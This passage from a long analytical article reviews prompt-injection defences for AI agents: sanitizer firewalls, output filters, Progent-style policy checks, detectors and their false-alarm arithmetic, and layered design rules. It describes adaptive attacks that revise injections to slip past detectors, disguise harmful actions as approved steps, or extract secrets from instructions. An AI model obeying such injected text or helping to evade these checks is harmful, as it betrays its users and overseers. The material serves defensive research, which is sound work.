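Yu and colleagues do this with a method they call tool-result parsing. Before a tool runs, a language model specifies the data the agent needs, its format and the values that would make sense. An age, for instance, should be a number between 0 and 120. After the tool runs, the model extracts only that data. When a task needs a long passage, such as the body of an email to summarise, the method gives the passage to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the model removes the words that prompted the call.

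Bhagwatkar and colleagues place two "firewalls", both prompted language models, between the agent and its tools. The Minimizer removes unnecessary private data from what the agent sends to a tool. The Sanitizer rewrites the tool's response, leaving out anything that looks like an injection.

Both teams tested their methods on AgentDojo with similar static attacks, which add a planted message that claims to be important.

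| Method | Agent's model | Attack success, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-result parsing | gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% → 0.5% | 61.9% → 48.5% |
| Tool-result parsing | Qwen3-32B | 29.8% → 0.1% | 83.5% → 45.4% |
| Minimizer | GPT-4o | 57.7% → 18.2% | 83.0% → 70.0% |
| Sanitizer | GPT-4o | 57.7% → 0% | 83.0% → 74.1% |

In this table, the Sanitizer has the best balance between stopping attacks and completing tasks, though the two teams used different models. Tool-result parsing stopped nearly every attack but reduced the number of tasks Qwen3-32B completed by almost half. Much of that loss came from the check on long passages, in which the model often misclassified ordinary text as a trigger and deleted it. With extraction alone, Qwen3-32B completed 63.9% of tasks. The average attack success rate, which also counts runs with no attack, was 0.8%,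 compared with 0.1% for the full method.

These methods resemble typed fields, but a model does the filtering, and hostile text can mislead that model too. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with attacks of increasing strength. An existing AgentDojo attack never got past the Sanitizer. Seven templates that disguised the injection as trustworthy background information succeeded in 12.5% of cases. An automated attack that took the defence into account and revised its text up to ten times succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. The same sequence got past PromptArmor, the judge that finds and deletes injections, in 75.5% of cases.

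The Sanitizer is therefore a better filter than PromptArmor on this test, but its 0% on the static benchmark did not predict how it would perform against a determined attacker. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also consider the benchmarks too easy. Yu and colleagues report no adaptive attacks, and they acknowledge that their method would let through the false address for Doctor John, because it is the kind of data the agent asked for.

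### An output filter that leaked nothing

A filter in ordinary code avoids this weakness. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared nine configurations of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developer's instructions contained three secrets: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. An automated attacker, also running on Gemini, sent ten prompts per round. It kept the most successful ones, rewrote them using the chatbot's answers, and tried new strategies when it got stuck.

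The researchers scored each leak from 0 to 1 and treated a score of 0.9 as critical. Each secret in an answer added 0.3, the chatbot's name added 0.1, and each run of seven or more words copied from the instructions added 0.05.

| Configuration | Result |
|---|---|
| No defence | Complete leak within the first 25 rounds |
| Pattern rules and a model judge on the input | Critical leak in round 39 |
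| Security rules in the instructions | Critical leak in round 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | Critical leak in round 84 |
| Stated priority for the developer's instructions | Critical leak in round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the instructions | Critical leak in round 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | 23 minor leaks in 5,000 attacks |
| Output filter alone | No leaks in three runs of 500 rounds |
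| All defences including the output filter | No leaks in three runs of 500 rounds |

The output filter blocks any answer that contains text from the developer's instructions. The paper reports no leaks across 15,000 attacks. But it describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which makes 30,000 in total, or 15,000 for each of the two configurations with the filter.

A fixed check suited this task because the developer knew all three secrets in advance, each was a distinctive string that an ordinary answer would never contain, and every answer had to pass through the same code before the user saw it. The input defences had a much harder job, because an attacker can ask for a secret in countless ways.

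The scoring also favoured the filter, because both looked for exact copies of text. An answer that spelled out a secret letter by letter, or encoded it, would have passed the filter and scored zero, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. During the experiment, the attacker also learned things about the secrets from changes in the chatbot's refusals, without the chatbot printing them. The result therefore shows only that the filter reliably blocks exact copies. The researchers didn't measure how many harmless answers the filter blocked. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

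They also advise developers not to put secrets in a model's instructions. If a separate service holds the database key and uses it on the model's behalf, the model cannot reveal the key, even in encoded form.

A filter can't catch most harmful actions by looking for a fixed string. The reply "Dana will attend" is correct if Dana has accepted the invitation and harmful if she hasn't. A payment or file deletion can likewise be correct or harmful without looking any different. To tell which, code needs to know what the user authorised, which is why ToolFence and CaMeL start from the user's request.

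### Testing action-level defences against an adaptive attacker

The strongest claims for CaMeL and similar systems come mostly from static benchmarks, as did the early claims for detectors before Nasr and colleagues tested those detectors with adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues argue that defences which control an agent's actions need to be tested this way too, and they began by testing Progent.

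Progent checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with which arguments. The check is deterministic, but a language model writes the rules for each task and can update them as results come in. The researchers therefore aimed their adaptive attack at that model. They wrote a template that presented the harmful action as a routine, already approved step, so that the model would add it to the rules.

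They ran the test on three groups of AgentDojo tasks. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, served as the agent and also wrote the rules. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three runs, and its last row gives the share of tasks completed under attack.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
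| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average task completion | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack didn't raise it. Progent's developers had reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their adaptive attacks with GPT-4o. These results are encouraging compared with those for detectors, but the new test was far weaker than the one that defeated the detectors, because the attacker used a single handwritten template and no automated search.

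The adaptive attack may also have been a poor one. It did worse than the standard attack overall, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its polite disguise made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. They didn't run it against an undefended agent, so it's unclear how much of the 2.6% is due to Progent's strength and how much to the template's weakness. The workspace tasks don't help with the comparison, because the small model didn't follow the injections even without a defence. Each group contained only eight user tasks, and the three runs repeated the same ones.

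With this defence, the agent completed about two-fifths fewer tasks, and the system made roughly 15 times as many model calls per task. A stronger model might write better rules and lose fewer tasks. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building its products on this kind of defence, though they describe their result as preliminary.

*INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that run shell commands, and tested each with five models on 200 attack cases. Neither produced a reduction in attack success that the researchers could distinguish from chance. Both were simplified versions. The CaMeL-style one kept a policy derived from the user's request but left out the interpreter and the quarantined model, so the result doesn't refute CaMeL itself. It does suggest that adding a policy check to an existing agent may not provide the same guarantee. Such checks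 are also difficult in a shell, because a few permitted commands can do a great deal of damage.

Narisetty and colleagues identify a harder attack that they have not yet tried, which would reach its goal using only actions the rules already allow. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to answer the caterer's question about allergies. The rules have to let the assistant reply to the caterer using information from her private messages. An attacker in the caterer's position would try to influence which of those messages the assistant quotes.

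## How much weight detection can bear in a layered defence

Deterministic controls leave gaps. They can't ensure that a summary is true, and a rule that lets Dana's assistant reply to the caterer also gives the caterer some influence over the reply. How far a detector can fill these gaps depends on how rare attacks are, how many attempts an attacker gets, and whether the system's other layers fail on the same messages.

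### Why most alerts are false

Vigil's trained classifier caught 98.6% of Gakh and Bahsi's attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless requests at the setting they consider most practical. Suppose a company runs it on one million messages, 100 of them attacks. It should raise about 99 correct alerts (0.986 × 100) and 49,995 false ones (0.05 × 999,900), so only about one alert in 508 would be real.

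The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of messages that are attacks, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. When attacks are this rare, f matters far more than r. Perfect recall would add one or two correct alerts, while halving the false-positive rate would remove about 25,000 false ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 10,000.

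The table applies the formula to three results from earlier tests. They come from different test sets, so it doesn't rank the detectors.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigil's classifier, threshold 0.98 | 98.6% | 5% | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Vigil's classifier, threshold 0.999 | 96.8% | 1.4% | 97 | 13,999 | 0.7% |
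| PromptShield | 65% | 0.1% | 65 | 1,000 | 6% |

At one minute per alert, reviewing the alerts from the first row would take 835 hours. Staff who see 500 false alarms for every real attack will probably start to dismiss every alert. With PromptShield, the review would take less than 18 hours, but the detector would miss 35 of the 100 attacks.

The same classifier's alerts are more often correct where attacks are more common. If one message in 100 were an attack, about 17% of its alerts would be real. False alarms also matter less when the response to an alert is mild. Instead of holding back a flagged message, the assistant could summarise it in a session with no tools. Dana would still get her summary, and nobody would have to review the alert.

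A clean verdict looks much more informative than an alert. In the example, one message in 10,000 is an attack before the check, compared with about one in 680,000 of the messages that pass it. The lower rate holds only if the attacks resemble those in the test. A developer who treats a clean verdict as permission to act is relying on that rate, which an attacker can change more easily than any other number in the example.

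### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker may need only one message to get through. If the classifier had a 98.6% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss in n attempts would be

1 − 0.986ⁿ

For 50 attempts this is about 51%, and for 200 it is 94%.

Real attempts aren't independent. A classifier with fixed weights gives identical text the same score every time, so sending one message 50 times is no better than sending it once. An attacker who revises the message after each failure can learn what to change and do much better than the formula predicts. The 98.6% applies only to attacks that weren't adapted to the classifier, and recall falls when attackers adapt, as it did for BrowseSafe-Guard.

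Misses can also coincide across victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the model's tests and risks, points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If a thousand companies each had a 1.4% chance of missing that email, independently of one another, about 14 would miss it. If they all run the same classifier with the same settings, they will all catch it or all miss it, so the average is still 14, but there is a 1.4% chance that all 1,000 miss it.

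In tests of whole models, repeated attempts can succeed less often than the formula for independent attempts predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on an earlier Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% after ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, but 99% after 100.

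This is probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed on half of the tasks and succeed 9.4% of the time on the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is then 4.7%, as in the test. After ten attempts on each task, the attacker has succeeded on 31% of all tasks, and after 100 attempts on 50%, where the rate stops rising. The average therefore understates the risk to a company whose task is in the vulnerable half.

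A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the same pattern when it controls a computer through its graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 98% after about 20. Safeguards lowered the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%, so a persistent attacker still succeeded more often than not.

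### From a missed message to harm

A missed message does harm only if the model follows it and the system permits the resulting action. The chance that an attack does harm is therefore a product:

P(harm) = P(miss) × P(follow | miss) × P(permit | miss and follow)

The vertical bar means "given that". If the detector misses 10% of 1,000 attacks, 100 reach the model. If the model follows 20% of those, it proposes 20 harmful actions, and if the system permits half of them, 10 do harm. Halving the detector's miss rate would cut the number that do harm to 5. Removing the tool those actions need would cut it to zero, even if the detector missed every attack.

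Some harms can occur without a permission step. If the caterer's message makes a summary false, the software will still display the summary, since doing so requires no permission. Unless Dana checks the original message, the only protections are detection and the model's resistance to injection.

The conditions in the formula matter because the layers affect each other's results. In the contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran, emails that evaded the detectors were worse at steering the model. Multiplying the overall rates of evading the detectors and triggering the email tool gives about 5%, but only about 2% of submissions did both, so the combined defence was stronger than the product suggests.

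An attacker who can observe the final result keeps revising a message until it passes the detector and the attack succeeds. The defender can then no longer count on some messages failing after they pass the detector.

### When two detectors miss the same attacks

Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks seem to miss only 1% together, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. This is true only if their misses are independent. In general,

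P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses)

Suppose detectors A and B each miss 10 of the same 100 attacks when run alone. If 8 of the attacks that A misses also get past B, the pair misses 8%, so adding B catches only two more attacks. B doesn't improve the pair's recall by catching attacks that A already catches.

False alarms also combine. The table assumes that each detector misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages.

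| Relation between their errors | Rule for flagging | Attacks missed, per 100 | Harmless messages flagged, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Either detector flags it | 1 | 97.5 |
| Independent | Both detectors flag it | 19 | 2.5 |
| Identical | Either rule | 10 | 50 |

If two detectors are independent and either can raise an alert, the company catches nine more attacks per 100 than with one detector, but it gets almost twice as many false alarms. In the example with a million messages, there would be about 97,500 false alarms.

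Detectors tend to share blind spots if they were trained on the same public collections or if they all check only the message text. Attackers also don't choose messages at random, so if 8% of possible messages get past both detectors and an attacker finds one, the miss rate for that message is 100%. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks succeeded against combinations of detectors.

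A developer can check whether two detectors share blind spots by counting the attacks that both miss, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates. The test should include attacks revised to evade both detectors.

### What detection adds in developers' own tests

Anthropic has published attack success rates with and without its safeguards. The table gives these rates with the models' reasoning turned on. The figures for Fable 5.1 come from its September card and the rest from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. "Probes" is Anthropic's name for detectors that inspect a tool's results before the model acts on them. Auto mode combines probes with a classifier that can block the model's tool calls.

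| Setting and model | Safeguard added | Successful attempts, before and after | Scenarios with at least one success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Fable 5.1 | Probes | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | Probes | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Sonnet 5 | Probes | 2.25% → 1.46% | 4 → 4 of 14 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | Auto mode | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
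| Browser, Opus 5 | Auto mode | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, the probes stopped nearly four-fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario and still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 2.05% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 scenarios. The successes were clearly concentrated in certain scenarios, which the probes did much less to protect.

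The probes did little for agents that control a computer through its graphical interface. They somewhat reduced the share of attempts that succeeded, but the number of breached scenarios rose from seven to eight out of 14, which is probably noise in such a small test.

The coding and computer-use attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it later attacked. A real attacker knows the target less well and risks discovery with every attempt. However, Gray Swan trained this version against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged against the current ones, so an attacker trained against the current models and their probes might do better. Gray Swan has since built a stronger version.

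The browser results are by far the best in the table. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes an optimistic view of them, but notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The zero covers ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Even for new scenarios of the same kind, zero breaches in 129 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. According to the September card, testers first developed its browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to later models. If the July test used the same attacks, nobody had revised them to get past auto mode.

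A company can also improve safeguards without changing the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives a hijack rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards of 0.5% in May and 0.08% in July. Either the safeguards had improved or Anthropic had tested a different set.

Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat auto mode's two layers "independently", because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. This separation should make the layers less likely to miss the same attack, but it doesn't make their failures statistically independent, since an attacker can write text that both disguises the instruction and makes the resulting action look authorised. The browser figures cover the two layers together, so they can't show how often both would miss the same attack.

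Layers can also weaken one another. Claude Fable 5.1 has a separate classifier that detects cybersecurity misuse and passes some requests to the older Opus 4.8. In the coding test without probes, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests it handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The misuse classifier had therefore sent most of the test to the model that was more vulnerable to prompt injection. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, however, attacks succeeded at about the same low rate against both models.

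Opus 5's attack success rate in coding without probes rose from 0.56% in the July card to 2.68% in the September card. The fallback probably also explains this rise, since September's tests were the first to include it. Anyone comparing defences should therefore test the complete system that users will get, including its fallbacks.

The choice of model can matter more than the detector. In the September coding test, Claude Sonnet 5 without probes had a lower attack success rate (0.3%) than Fable 5.1 with them. Models also differed widely on the separate benchmark, which Gray Swan built with several developers and with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Within fifteen attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 1.0% of cases, even without its injection probes. The rate for the best model from another company was 9.2%, and for most it was between 24% and 53%. The benchmark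 reuses attacks from earlier contests, so these figures don't show how the models would fare against attacks designed for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes.

Buyers can't easily make the same before-and-after comparison for other developers. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gave a single robustness score, measured with known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) later reported that the company's latest models scored too near the maximum on commonly used robustness tests for the results to reveal much. OpenAI has therefore trained a model to find new attacks automatically. This should produce harder tests, but buyers would still need results with the detector on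 and off to know what the detector adds.

### The case for more varied detectors

Some developers hope to raise the attacker's costs by combining detectors that work in very different ways. Munirathinam, an independent researcher, makes the best case for this in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, which first appeared in April 2026. The argument is that a message which must satisfy several unrelated checks at once is harder to write than one that must get past a stronger version of a single check. Munirathinam's open-source tool, prompt-shield, adds four methods from other fields to the usual patterns and classifier:

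- A style detector looks for a sudden change of author within a document, because an attacker rarely writes like the person whose text surrounds the injection.
- An alignment detector, adapted from the comparison of genetic sequences, matches text to known attacks while allowing for synonyms and inserted words.
- A near-miss counter lowers the threshold for a source whose messages keep scoring just below it.
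- A decoy tool has no legitimate use, so any attempt to call it is strong evidence of an attack.

The near-miss counter and the decoy tool are the most promising, because they use evidence beyond the wording of a single message. In a test of the counter, one source sent ten messages that scored 0.65, just below the threshold of 0.7. The detector then blocked that source's eleventh message, which scored 0.63, but let through a message with the same score from another source. The counter makes it riskier to probe the detector from one address, but it doesn't stop an attacker who practises on a private copy or keeps changing addresses.

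Munirathinam also tested adaptive attacks, reworded to avoid a particular detector. The alignment detector caught 19 of 20 attacks before the rewording and none after, and the style detector caught all 20 before and none after. The complete set of detectors still caught all 20 attacks adapted to the style detector, and caught 14 with the trained classifier switched off.

These results support the argument less than they seem to. The trained classifier flagged all 20 attacks by itself, so the perfect score didn't depend on combining detectors. Nobody had adapted the attacks to the classifier or to the pattern rules. The alignment detector also takes its list of known attacks from the tool's own pattern rules, so the two are less independent than their origins suggest. Three pattern rules flagged eight, three and three of the attacks. If no attack was flagged by more than one rule, the rules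 could account for all 14 detections without the alignment detector.

Adding the alignment detector also raised false alarms from 3 to 13 on 339 harmless texts chosen to resemble attacks. Munirathinam presents the adaptive tests as preliminary and plans to attack every layer in turn in a larger study. It is reasonable to expect varied detectors to make attacks harder, but nobody will know how much harder until someone runs such a test.

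### Detection as an alarm

Detection can serve the more modest aim of raising alerts and catching common attacks, a role that Nasr and colleagues also consider useful. *Beyond Pattern Matching* provides some support for this. Munirathinam tested the paper's pattern rules on 8,276 attacks that were not used to design them. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions and about 99% of those that tried to extract data, but only about 37% of subtler indirect injections. A lightweight detector can thus remove many crude attacks and leave fewer for the rest of the system to handle.

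When attacks are rare, most alerts are false, so alerts based on message text need support from other evidence. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool use. Attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. If a flagged email leads the assistant to try a tool it isn't allowed to use, an administrator has a much better reason to investigate than the flag alone would give.

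An alert also has to arrive in time. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), Poireault reports on Ariel Fogel, a security researcher at Pillar Security and OWASP contributor. Fogel argues for monitoring that works as fast as the agents, because attacks can unfold in minutes or hours, and wants to pair it with automatic containment and short-lived credentials. For Dana's assistant, containment might mean that an alert immediately removes its sending tools for the rest of the session, and a person could review the incident later.

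### Putting fixed rules first

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre favours design over detection. In a December 2025 article for the centre, David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C argues that nobody can fully fix it in a language model.

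Designers should assume that an attacker who controls the model's input can use every tool the model can use, and should restrict those tools with ordinary code. A simple rule is that while the model processes someone's text, it has no more privileges than the person who wrote it. For example, a caterer who emails Dana isn't allowed to search Dana's mailbox, so Dana's assistant shouldn't be able to search it while processing the caterer's email. The rule applies to every outside message, whether or not a detector flags it.

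David C is wary of deny-lists because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in infinitely many ways. Marking outside text as data can make attacks harder, but he warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Those responsible for a system should accept that some risk will remain and manage it in how they design, build and operate the system. If the system can't tolerate that risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

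Willison (2026) similarly advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, while accepting that training by the leading developers appears to make attacks much harder. Willison was discussing a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed, and pointed out that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

Fixed rules have weaknesses too. According to Fogel, lists of permitted commands made some attacks easier, because the agent already had approval for every command the attacker needed. In other attacks, the agent's output changed the limits of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. Meta's "rule of two" allows an agent at most two of three things without human approval: private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Fogel considers this a useful rule of thumb but not a complete defence, since researchers have shown attacks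 that need only two of the three. For example, an attacker who can't send data out may still be able to delete it.

Strict designs can also prevent useful work, as CaMeL's results on ordinary tasks show, so companies tend to combine them with detectors. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines its Prompt Shields detector with FIDES, a system that tracks where information came from and applies fixed rules to its use.

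The disagreement is partly about different kinds of harm. Fixed rules can stop an assistant from paying a stranger but not from misreporting Thursday's menu. Detection can reduce the number of false summaries, where an occasional miss is tolerable. The evidence for varied detectors is too limited to justify relying on them to protect payments.

### Deciding by consequence

A developer can assume that the detector has missed an attack and ask what the worst result would be. Whether someone can undo the damage matters more than how routine the action looks. A user can correct a mistaken acceptance with another email, but can't recall private data once an outsider has read it.

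It is also safer to let a detector remove permissions but never grant them. When it flags something, the system can take away the assistant's tools or send an action to Dana for approval. A clean verdict should leave the ordinary restrictions in place, because an adaptive attacker tries to obtain one. A false alarm then causes some inconvenience, and a miss leaves the system no less protected than it would be without the detector.

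The table applies this approach to Dana's assistant. Where the table rules out exposure to untrusted text, the tool must not be available in any session that has read outside content, including content passed on by another agent. Dana can still make the payment herself, using account details from a record that outsiders can't edit.

| Worst result of a missed attack | Examples | What detection may decide | What else the system needs |
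|---|---|---|---|
| Minor inconvenience | Sorting mail, adding a warning, leaving a flagged message out of a summary | It may decide alone | A notice to Dana and access to the original |
| False information that Dana can check | Summaries, draft replies | It may add a warning or leave out a source | Links to the sources, and Dana sends any reply herself |
| An action that someone can undo | Accepting an invitation, adding a calendar entry | It may block the action but not approve it | A second control, such as fixed recipients and typed fields, or confirmation of the exact call |
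| A leak of private data | Replying to an outsider after searching private mail, loading an outside image | It may block the action but not approve it | A second control in code that limits which data the assistant can read and where it can send it |
| Serious or irreversible damage | Paying a new account, deleting the only copy of a record, changing access rights | It may only raise an alert | No exposure to untrusted text |
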